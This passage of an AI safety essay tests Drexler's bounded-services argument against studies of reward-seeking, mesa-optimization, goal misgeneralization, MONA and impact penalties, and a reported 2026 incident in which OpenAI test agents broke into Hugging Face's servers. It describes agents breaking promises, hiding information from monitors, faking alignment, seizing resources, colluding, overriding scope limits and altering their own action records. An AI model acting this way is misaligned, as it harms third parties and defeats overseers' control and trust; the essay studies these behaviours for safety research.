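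In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

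The researchers then gave each model a programming task that required a certain editing tool, but had it promise a supervisor not to use that tool. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when the described grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The researchers also compared harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding tests. The influence of the grader's supposed preferences generally grew during training, while the results of conflicts between users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law changed much less.

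These results count against any claim that reward can matter only to the training system. The models received no reward during the test, yet their behaviour depended on what they believed about rewards. Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run, which included no safety training and used mostly short tasks, so their percentages may not apply to finished products. The results also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another aim. This difference matters to Drexler because a model's goal is still bounded if it wants only a good score on its present task, but not if it seeks good scores so that it can pursue something later.

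### Agents that keep learning after release

Drexler writes that learning and action can "be fused in a single system", though he thinks learning can be more effective when the two are separate. He also warns that the levels of developer, training system and agent "can be collapsed". Current coding agents collapse these levels to different degrees.

The software company Cursor develops Composer, an agent that writes and edits programs. According to Cursor's *Composer*, its developers trained the agent on real software problems in large collections of code, with the same kinds of search and editing tools that it uses in production. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training they later added that uses data from released versions. In a cycle of about five hours, they collect users' reactions to the current version, turn them into rewards,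 adjust the model and test the result before releasing it. In one comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

This is close to Drexler's description of driving, with pooled experience, central training and a test before each release. The short cycle brings the levels closer together, because what the agent does to its users in the morning can change its policy by the afternoon. Jackson and colleagues found two problems with this. At first, their system discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer could therefore avoid the risk of a negative reward on hard tasks by issuing a broken command, and it learned to do so deliberately. It also began asking users for clarification to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers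 noticed both behaviors and changed the scoring, which they could do because they still controlled a separate training process.

Other agents improve without any change to the policy. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents whose trained parameters stay fixed while an external memory stores corrections and reports of success or failure. With the memory, one language model succeeded on a first attempt 2.6 times as often as with a fixed library of reference material. Drexler's remark that a trained agent learns nothing by acting remains true of the policy, but not of the agent as a whole. Developers can still inspect the memory, erase it or withhold it for a given task, so they retain some of the control he wanted. But they can no longer be sure that the agent begins each task in the state in which they tested it, and a memory could also carry aims from one task to the next.

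*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) goes further by updating the model itself while it is in use. The system stores an agent's experiences and trains on them repeatedly in the background, because a real situation, unlike a game, can't be restarted. On an adversarial task, the updates carried over to new situations better than placing past experience in the model's input, and the model forgot less. Acting and training still run as separate processes, but together they form one continuously changing service.

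Competition may not favour separation here as it does in driving. A car gains little from learning on its own because most roads pose similar problems. An office assistant or coding agent may gain a lot from learning the habits of one workplace, and Jackson and colleagues are already exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Testing every update before release would delay the adaptation customers are paying for, so developers will have a commercial reason to test less.

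## Whether training on bounded tasks produces bounded goals

Developers can train a system on hour-long tasks, score only what happens within the hour, and still not know what goal it has learned. The orthogonality thesis implies that a capable system with a bounded goal is possible, but not that training on bounded tasks will produce one. Drexler needs to show that it will, because long-term subgoals are a waste of effort only for an agent that doesn't care about the long term.

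Drexler doesn't assume that training on bounded tasks produces bounded goals, and he writes that the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviours in AI systems "must be a real concern". His main answer is that strong optimization, which many writers on AI risk see as a source of danger, can keep a system's abilities and plans within its task.

### Optimization that charges for computation

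Drexler argues that training will remove abilities a task doesn't need. His argument depends on developers penalizing the use of resources those abilities require, such as parameters, training time and running time.

Drexler extends the argument to planning. A perverse plan achieves a stated goal by means nobody wanted, and a system needs knowledge and computation to devise one. If training has left the system with only what its task requires, it may be unable to form such a plan. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, this could protect people from dangers the developers never considered.

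We can write the training score as

J = R − λC

where R is the reward for the task, C is the computation the system uses, and λ is the price of computation. Suppose that λ is 0.1 and three policies each earn a reward of 10. A policy that attends only to the task uses 10 units of computation and scores 9. Another also spends 2 units planning for the period after the task, so it scores 8.8, and training will discourage the extra planning. The last policy has an open-ended goal, but nothing in training gives it a reason to plan further ahead, so it also uses 10 units and scores 9. The charge removes the planning in the second policy without giving training any reason to prefer the first policy to the last.

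Drexler says a system trained to serve other systems might perform unknown tasks, but that these tasks won't be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". This does not rule out an open-ended goal that is irrelevant to the task but uses almost no resources until the system has a chance to act on it.

The argument also depends on conditions that Drexler considers natural for AI services. He says optimization will tend to reduce risk when the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and when developers penalize both resource use and unintended effects that matter to people. These conditions are plausible for a program that only translates, since customers pay for speed and any ability to plan a car journey would use resources without improving the translations.

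They fit large general models less well. Developers train one model on programming, conversation, research and many other tasks, so an ability that is useless for one request is useful for another. Because tasks can share an ability, storing it takes less capacity per task. Planning is among the most widely useful abilities, so training will strengthen it even if computation is expensive. Developers can penalize long chains of reasoning, but they also sell models that reason at length because customers want hard problems solved.

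Drexler notes that λ, the penalty on computation during training, needn't match the market price of computation. Developers could deliberately set it high to get a system with little capacity for planning outside its task. This is a sensible safety measure, but it sacrifices some of the generality that makes large models valuable, so competition alone may not lead developers to adopt it.

### When the trained system does its own searching

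The main opposing argument appeared in 2019, the same year as Drexler's report. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues distinguished what developers optimize a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. Drexler gave feedback on earlier versions of the paper.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though its designer optimized it to hold water in a bottle. Training is an optimizer because it searches for network parameters that score well on the developers' objective. If the resulting network also searches through plans using an objective of its own, it is a second optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is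 whatever happened to produce good results in training, which may differ from the developers' objective.

They offer a simple model of when training would produce such a network. Let P be the total optimization that training can apply, measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Let N be the number of different situations the system faces, each of which needs its own policy. If the network does x bits of searching when it runs, and training must spend f(x) bits to build that ability, each situation receives

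(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Training has to divide its effort among all N situations, while the network can apply its whole search to the one in front of it.

Suppose P is 1,000 and every bit of search ability takes 50 bits to build. With 10 situations, a network that does no searching gets 100 bits of optimization in each, while one that searches as much as possible gets only 20. With 100 situations, the first network gets 10 bits in each and the second still gets 20, so searching is better. The real relationship is unlikely to be this simple, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model relies on questionable assumptions. But the calculation suggests that a general model is more likely to become an optimizer than a narrow service. They draw the same conclusion, and mention building many individual AI services as a possible way to make mesa-optimizers less likely while remaining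 competitive.

Their analysis creates a difficulty for Drexler's proposal to penalize computation. He would restrict both model capacity and the computation used to run a model, among other things, and these two restrictions may have opposite effects. Penalizing running time discourages a network from searching, as he would hope. Limiting the network's size can encourage search, because a short search procedure may replace a long list of memorized responses. For example, a general method for solving mazes can take less space to store than the turns of one very long maze.

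"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls even the penalty on running time "a double-edged sword". If a network does become an optimizer, the penalty favours an objective that is quick to compute, even if it only roughly matches the intended one. The paper gives the example of a child who cares only about passing on its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury might slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. A service trained under a tight limit on computation could similarly acquire an easily computed substitute for its intended goal.

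A substitute goal could still be bounded. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about one that extends across training updates to the network. In their example, training rewards a robot for reaching corner A of a grid, but the robot's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. Developers can change its goal only during the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, they change its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three. The robot therefore behaves perfectly in training to preserve its wrong goal.

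"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives three conditions for deceptive alignment, in which a system performs well in training to avoid being modified. The system's objective must extend across parameter updates, it must understand what training is selecting for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. If its objective ends with the current run, it has no reason to protect that objective from later changes. The paper leaves open what would make the first condition likely, but suggests that the most plausible cause is a training setup in which actions have permanent consequences across episodes or good performance otherwise requires planning between them. Drexler's bounded tasks avoid this particular cause.

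### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines how a goal might extend past the end of an episode even when training doesn't directly encourage this. He distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit that developers choose to call one, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actually penalizes a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions.

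The bounds on a task can differ from the bounds on the goals that training produces. If developers score a coding agent by how much of its work remains in a program a week later, the incentivized episode, meaning the period over which training directly rewards results, lasts at least a week, even if the agent finished in ten minutes. Training that runs from January to July can't directly penalize a system for ignoring what happens in August, because no update depends on those events. We therefore have to look at the training process to find how long the episode is.

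A 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues, which Carlsmith describes, shows how easily training on separate episodes can produce behaviour that benefits later ones. Each day, an agent could take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, the agent should keep the unit. Carlsmith reports that simple agents trained with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE, learned to keep it. Some agents trained with Q-learning, another common method, gave the reward away almost 90 per cent of the time, even though the developers had set the algorithm to ignore later episodes. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. If an agent usually gives the reward away, it often receives 10 units from the day before on the days it gives, so its estimate for giving is high.

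These agents acted in ways that lowered their reward in one episode and raised it in the next. They were too simple for this to be evidence that they cared about the future, but it shows that dividing training into episodes doesn't guarantee that agents will treat each episode separately.

Even if developers identify the incentivized episode correctly, they may not be able to tell from the reward how far into the future a system's goal extends. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins in ten minutes could learn a goal of collecting coins within those ten minutes or over all time. The table gives invented scores for both goals in three training situations.

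| Situation | Wants coins in these ten minutes | Wants coins over all time | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model does affects later coins | Collects 10 | Collects 10 | Reward favours neither goal |
| The model can spend 3 coins on a machine that pays out after the ten minutes | Collects 10 | Buys the machine and keeps 7 | Reward favours the shorter goal |
| The machine is available, but the model expects a low score to change its goal | Collects 10 | Leaves the machine and collects 10 | Reward favours neither goal |

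REINFORCE updates a model using its observations, actions and rewards, but not its reasons for acting. If a bounded goal and an open-ended goal produce the same actions throughout training, they also produce the same rewards. Which goal the model learns then depends on other factors, such as which is easier for the network to represent.

Carlsmith gives an argument on each side. Goals don't usually come with time limits, so a model trained to solve mathematics problems in five minutes may still care whether someone solves a problem after the time is up. Making it indifferent could require extra work that developers don't know how to do. But training penalizes a longer-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers the score. If the model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging humanity to solve the problem within a century, it would get no marks, and training would discourage whatever led it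 to write the letter.

Developers can strengthen this pressure by offering the model chances to sacrifice present reward for later gains, as in the second row of the table. This is a practical addition to Drexler's argument because a long-term goal that would otherwise not reduce the model's reward now does. The weakness, shown in the third row, is that a model that understands its training may turn down these chances to preserve its goal. Carlsmith therefore sees value in shaping a model's goals before it understands its training, and in learning to detect when it does.

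He calls a model a schemer if it seeks reward during training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. A model whose goal ends with the episode has much less reason to hide its aims. If it has learned to satisfy its curiosity even by dishonest means, it will generally do so when a test gives it the chance, even if it knows developers will penalize it and change later versions. A bounded goal makes some mistakes easier to find, although a model can still hide its aims to avoid being interrupted during a long episode.

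A model whose only goal was a high score on the current task could have produced Højmark and colleagues' results for o3, so those results don't show that o3 was a schemer.

### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments have shown that training can produce the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave 10 points and nothing else gave any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

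The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward used in training had been correct, but getting the coin and going right had always earned the same score.

Langosco and colleagues tested what an agent had learned by letting it pass through the wall at the end. It kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the part of the training system that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. One training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the intended goal.

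More varied training greatly reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported that an agent using a different algorithm learned the correct goal without any reward information from the changed levels. However, that agent continued to learn in those levels, which Langosco's agents could not do.

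A related game, in which an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, is closer to the worry about instrumental subgoals. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key, so keys were only a means to that reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

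This weakens the argument that bounded training will remove wasteful subgoals. Collecting extra keys wasn't wasteful in the training levels, so training didn't discourage it. A service could similarly learn to acquire more money or computing power than a new task needs if acquiring them had usually helped in the past.

The agents in these games had wrong goals, but the experiments don't show that they had persistent ones. The agents tended to go right in every level, yet there is no evidence that they did anything in one level to affect another. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent can keep moving right out of a simple learned habit, without representing a goal or searching for ways to achieve it.

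### Shortening the horizon of training

Developers who can't reliably detect a bad long-term strategy could train the system so that it gains nothing by learning one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a method for this at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (2025). The senior author was Rohin Shah, who also wrote a summary of Drexler's report that helped clarify the services model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to the reward that follows immediately and all the later rewards in the episode. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, uses only

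immediate reward + approval

for each step. An overseer gives the approval by judging how useful the step is likely to be later, without waiting to observe what actually happens. The system can still learn to make long-term plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea. Drexler's suggestion of rewarding an adviser for the expected results of its advice, rather than the actual results, has a similar purpose.

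Farquhar and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. MONA targets hacks that need at least two coordinated steps. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An automated judge scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then poor programs that passed them.

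The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and checked the programs against separate, high-quality tests. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards, while MONA produced better programs. Both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether success on the second step could reinforce what the model did on the first.

In another experiment, the model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to approve the loan from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to avoid the penalty by hiding the nationality in its wording. It described the same finances more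 negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and based its decision on the difference. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's decisions changed. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

This is a problem for Drexler's condition that developers penalize unintended effects. The developers did penalize mentions of nationality, but the model learned to use nationality in a way the monitor couldn't detect. The penalty may not have caused the concealment, however. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and its use of nationality was still hidden. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

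Both tasks were bounded in duration, with only two steps each. The hacks still worked because both steps belonged to the same episode. A short task therefore doesn't prevent an agent from corrupting how developers judge it, if the agent can do so before the task ends.

The third experiment allowed longer sequences. An agent in a simple grid had to push one of two blocks into a hole in view of a camera, and the episode was supposed to end when the camera detected the block going in. An agent that first blocked the camera could push in both blocks and collect the reward twice. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval scores, the agent did the intended task, but it began to block the camera as the horizon lengthened. When the approval scores were less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some settings it still completed the task without cheating.

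A longer horizon doesn't always lead to coordination. In a further experiment, which the researchers considered inconclusive, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of cooperating, including signalling through the size of their bids, but went back to competing. The researchers suspected that their training setup caused this.

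MONA's main drawback is that it also discourages good strategies when the overseer can't understand them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous AlphaGo move that top Go players first took for a blunder and recognized as brilliant only after the game. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. If the overseer could judge every step perfectly, MONA would not have this drawback, but developers would also have little need for it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems because they think the risks are still limited and developers can usually detect and correct reward hacking.

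The approval must also be independent of actual results. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the trained model learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of nationality returned. MONA also doesn't stop single-step hacks, such as writing a program that recognizes the test questions and returns the expected answers.

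These experiments provide the best support for a modified version of Drexler's claim, that developers can make some long-term strategies less likely by shortening the horizon over which training assigns credit, even when they can't recognize those strategies. The results concern plans within an episode, so they don't show that ordinary training produced a goal lasting beyond it or that MONA would remove such a goal. Farquhar and colleagues say that a model might still pursue reward hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere in its training.

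Training with a short horizon can also produce a goal with a much longer one. Carlsmith points out that developers might reward a model within minutes for actions that seem likely to increase a company's long-term profit. If they judged those actions well enough, the most successful model could be one that aimed at long-term profit.

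## Whether a bounded assignment keeps an agent's actions within bounds

Even if training has gone well and an agent wants only to finish its bounded task, it could do great damage along the way, because a small goal can require very large means. Drexler reports an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in a conversation around 1990 that a machine might try to play the best possible game of chess by converting everything it could reach into chess-playing machinery.

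The game in this example has an end, and nothing outside the board counts towards the result. Drexler writes in the same section that only goals "of indefinite scope and duration" give rise to the subgoals on Bostrom's list. Minsky's chess machine is a counterexample unless a bounded task must also have limited resources, a condition Drexler includes in other parts of his report. Under that condition, someone who asks for the best possible game without setting a computing budget hasn't assigned a bounded task.

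Part of the trouble is the phrase "best possible", since a player can always look for a better move. But Bostrom showed in *Superintelligence* that a fixed target doesn't solve the problem. He imagined an agent whose goal is to make a million paperclips. After making the millionth, it still can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. If it cares about nothing else, it has reason to count again, build better instruments and acquire resources for further checks, because even a tiny increase in certainty is worth having.

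### The price of being surer

Suppose that a finished task is worth 1, an unfinished one is worth 0, and an agent expects to succeed with probability 0.99. It could take 1,000 units of extra resources, such as hours of computing on other people's machines, and raise the probability to 0.999. If each unit costs the agent p, it takes them when

0.999 − 1,000p > 0.99,

which is true whenever p is below 0.000009. An agent that pays nothing will always take them.

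It may then want more. Suppose that every further 1,000 units removes nine tenths of the remaining chance of failure.

| Extra units taken | Chance of success | Gain from the last 1,000 units | Price per unit above which the agent leaves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.000009 |
| 2,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.0000009 |
| 3,000 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.00000009 |

At a price of 0.000001 per unit, each batch costs 0.001, so the agent takes the first batch and leaves the second. Each batch is worth only a tenth as much to the agent as the one before, so any price above zero eventually stops it, but without a price it never stops.

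A small penalty is enough here because the agent was already likely to succeed. If it has no chance of success with its own resources, and 1,000 more units would give it a chance of 0.1, it will take them whenever the penalty is below 0.0001 per unit, which is about eleven times the earlier threshold. The penalty also has to scale with the value of the task. If success is worth 100 instead of 1, every threshold is 100 times higher.

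A deadline doesn't change this calculation if the agent can get the resources quickly, which it couldn't do with the equipment in the earlier example. Suppose the agent has an hour, the work takes 50 minutes, and seizing the extra computers takes two minutes. It has time to spare, so it compares the same 0.009 with the same price. A tight deadline may even make matters worse, because asking the owner's permission could take a day, which the agent doesn't have. The deadline also limits only how long the agent works, but the owner may be without the computers for much longer.

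### Charging for resources and side effects

One remedy is Drexler's proposal to charge for resource use and for unintended effects that matter to people. Such charges can apply during training, as the previous section discussed. They can also enter the agent's own comparison of plans, as in the calculation above, but only if someone measures what the agent uses. Suppose that developers charge 0.00002 for each unit of computing the agent rents. The charge for the 1,000 units would be 0.02, and the agent would gain only 0.009 from them, so it won't rent them. If it can use a stranger's machines without being charged, it still gains the full 0.009, so a charge on rented computers alone gives it a reason to prefer stolen ones.

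A penalty for side effects could apply to the theft, but only if a monitor notices it. If the penalty is 1 and the monitor notices with probability d, the expected penalty is d. In the original example, the monitor needs to catch slightly more than 0.9 per cent of thefts to deter the agent, which seems easy. For the agent with the hopeless task, the monitor needs to catch more than 10 per cent. An agent that can interfere with the monitor may also lower d.

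Developers can enforce a limit instead of penalizing the agent for exceeding it. Drexler notes that a system can't perform a task that depends on information it doesn't have, and that developers can control what passes into a system even when they don't understand its inner workings. A translation program with no network connection can't rent a computer, even if it would accept the penalty for doing so. He says these considerations apply at any level of intelligence. This is true when the information really is absent, but whether a barrier keeps information out depends on the barrier and on the agent's skill at finding gaps, so a more capable agent needs a better barrier.

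### Low-impact measures

Another approach is to penalize the agent for changing the world at all, whatever it used to do so. Drexler refers to the work of Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who developed this idea in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). In its simplest form, the agent maximizes

u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R measures how much the world differs from what it would have been if nobody had switched the agent on, and μ sets the weight of that difference. The paperclip agent will leave the 1,000 units alone if taking them adds more than 0.009 to μR.

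Penalizing an agent for changing the world has an advantage over penalizing it for using computing power, because taking over a stranger's machines changes the world even if no meter records it. Developers also don't have to list every kind of damage in advance, but they do have to decide which changes count. Almost any action moves countless air molecules, and if a measure included them, they would outweigh everything else. A coarser measure, based on a limited number of facts about the world, could miss a change that people care about.

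The weight μ is hard to set for a similar reason. If it is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the agent accepts damage for a slightly better result. Useful work also has an impact: a new medicine might change millions of lives, and a neutral measure would count the recoveries as well as any harm. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss ways of allowing the intended impact, but developers must then specify which effects they intend, which is part of the work a general measure was supposed to save them. Low-impact measures therefore suit an order for paperclips better than medical research.

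### Quantilizers

Both approaches above try to correct the score, but the agent still searches for the plan that scores highest. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed weakening the search. The designer starts with a set of ordinary actions, such as those human workers would take, and the probability of each. A quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the best tenth when q is 0.1.

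This limits how often the agent does anything strange. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the ordinary ones, so for any harm whose cost is never negative,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from an ordinary action.

If one worker in a million would seize other people's computers to fill a paperclip order, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so on each order. An agent that always chooses the highest-scoring plan might do it every time. The quantilizer's guarantee holds even if the designer never thought of computer theft, whereas a list of forbidden acts or penalties covers only what the designer thought to include.

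The guarantee weakens as the task gets harder. Suppose that only one ordinary attempt in a million succeeds. A quantilizer that usually succeeds then needs a q of about one millionth, and an action that was one in a million among the ordinary ones could become almost certain. If the task is impossible by honest means, the only successful attempts in the collection may be dishonest, and a small enough q will select those. Developers also need a trustworthy collection to start from. Human work might be enough for paperclips, but not for a task that no human can do. Small risks also accumulate. An agent that takes on a million orders could seize computers in as many as ten of them without breaking the guarantee.

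### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and it had disabled certain safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability.

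The assignment was narrow. OpenAI let METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the safety organization Redwood Research examine the agents' reasoning and messages. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw in its target and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI also meant the agents to work in isolation from the internet and from one another.

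Many of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents with these tasks looked for other ways to pass and came across traces of one another while doing so. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and around 700 joined the attack. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among those 198. This fits the calculation that extra resources are worth far more to an agent with a hopeless task than to one that is already likely to succeed.

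Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day and disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

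The first explanation was that the agents wanted to copy the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do.

METR concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still described looking up solutions as a primary motive, but it also gave the scorer an important role. By the time of the attack, most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified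 flaw. Many kept working for days to get around this second check, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it, so they could have submitted the flag and received full marks.

These agents resemble Bostrom's paperclip maker, which keeps going after it has made its million paperclips in order to be more certain that it succeeded. But the paperclip maker correctly believes there is a tiny chance it failed, while OpenAI's agents wrongly believed they would probably fail. Bostrom's example suggests an agent single-minded enough to pursue the last fraction of a per cent of certainty. The incident required only that the agents be mistaken about the scorer and willing to use other people's systems to deal with it.

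One agent nearly performed the calculation in this section. It had prepared a way to tamper with the scoring and was about to submit its answer, a flag in which it was more than 90 per cent confident. It estimated that the tampering would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and put the risk of it going wrong at perhaps more than 20 per cent. It removed the tampering and submitted the flag. The reasoning that METR quotes is sensible, but the only downside it includes is the risk to the agent's own result.

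METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as wanting shared equipment or access more generally, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group. METR didn't check these classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, supplying about 5 per cent of the agents. The rest came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

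Wanting to help other agents is different from pursuing a bounded goal by excessive means. METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments whose results would be useful to the others but which would probably ruin their own attempts. One was reluctant to give up its very large remaining budget, but others persuaded it, partly because it believed it already had almost no chance of passing. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering whatever might be useful to the group. These agents had taken on aims that nobody had assigned them, so even a perfect limit on how they did their original tasks would have addressed only part of the problem.

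The evidence on shutdown is harder to interpret. Some language models interfered with being switched off, and researchers disagreed in 2025 over whether the models were trying to finish their tasks or responding to unclear instructions.

### Agents that knew the limits

METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognized in their reasoning that their behaviour was unintended. It found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task, so a misunderstanding of the assignment does not explain the attack. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it lacked permission, but continued after a second agent posted an approval with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorization.

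A few agents refused to take part in the attack, calling it unethical or malicious. In another case, an agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and a second agent vetoed the idea as unwanted contact or social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). But METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. It searched the records and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

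This shows that telling an agent its limits does not ensure that it will follow them. A written limit on scope affects an agent's choice only if the agent treats breaking the limit as a drawback when it compares plans. Most of these agents seem to have given that drawback less weight than a better chance of passing.

Their training probably helped to produce this balance. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a simulated social media site, but the site's interface offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Like the agents that learned to collect keys they no longer needed, these agents kept doing something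 that had earned reward in training after the circumstances that made it useful had ended.

The incident also illustrates how an agent might weaken a penalty by tampering with the evidence it relies on. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent made small alterations as tests. The agents were trying to mislead the automatic scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people. A penalty for side effects would depend on similar records if an automatic monitor applied it.

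METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read about 1,300 very long records, so they may have missed things. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though the researchers say readers were told about any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### Whether the incident refutes Drexler

The attack shows that a bounded task is not enough by itself to keep an agent within bounds. Drexler claims only that optimization will tend to reduce risk if certain conditions hold, and the ExploitGym runs met few of those conditions.

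| Drexler's condition | What the agents had |
|---|---|
| An objective limited in scope | Instructions that named one target and one flaw, but a scorer that ignored how they got the flag |
| An objective limited in time | A budget for each run, large enough in some cases to last for days |
| A cost for using resources | For some agents, far more computation for reasoning than OpenAI's products allow, because the company wanted to measure their full ability |
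| A cost for unintended effects | No such cost in the scorer, and earlier training that had sometimes rewarded going out of bounds |

The incident is therefore consistent with Drexler's conditional claim. It also doesn't contradict his argument that long-term subgoals waste effort during a short task, because the agents expected the attack to help within the task they were doing. But that argument doesn't cover serious harm that an agent can do within a short task. These agents had a few days, which was enough time to break into another company's servers.

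The incident is more damaging to Drexler's claim that these are "natural conditions for AI services", which implies that developers will usually meet them without special effort. OpenAI had strong reasons to meet them and didn't. Drexler could reply that this was a test of an experimental model, whereas customers of a real service would insist on low costs and few side effects. This is partly right, since OpenAI gave the agents such large budgets because it wasn't selling their work. But Drexler includes monitoring the quality of services among the bounded tasks that AI systems would perform, and he expects AI to automate research and development. That work includes tests of dangerous abilities, which will often require developers to remove the limits that a customer would want.

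If we blame every failure on a neglected condition, no evidence could count against Drexler's view. A fair test must establish the conditions first. Developers would penalize agents for using resources and causing side effects, give them tasks they couldn't complete honestly, and see whether they still went out of bounds.

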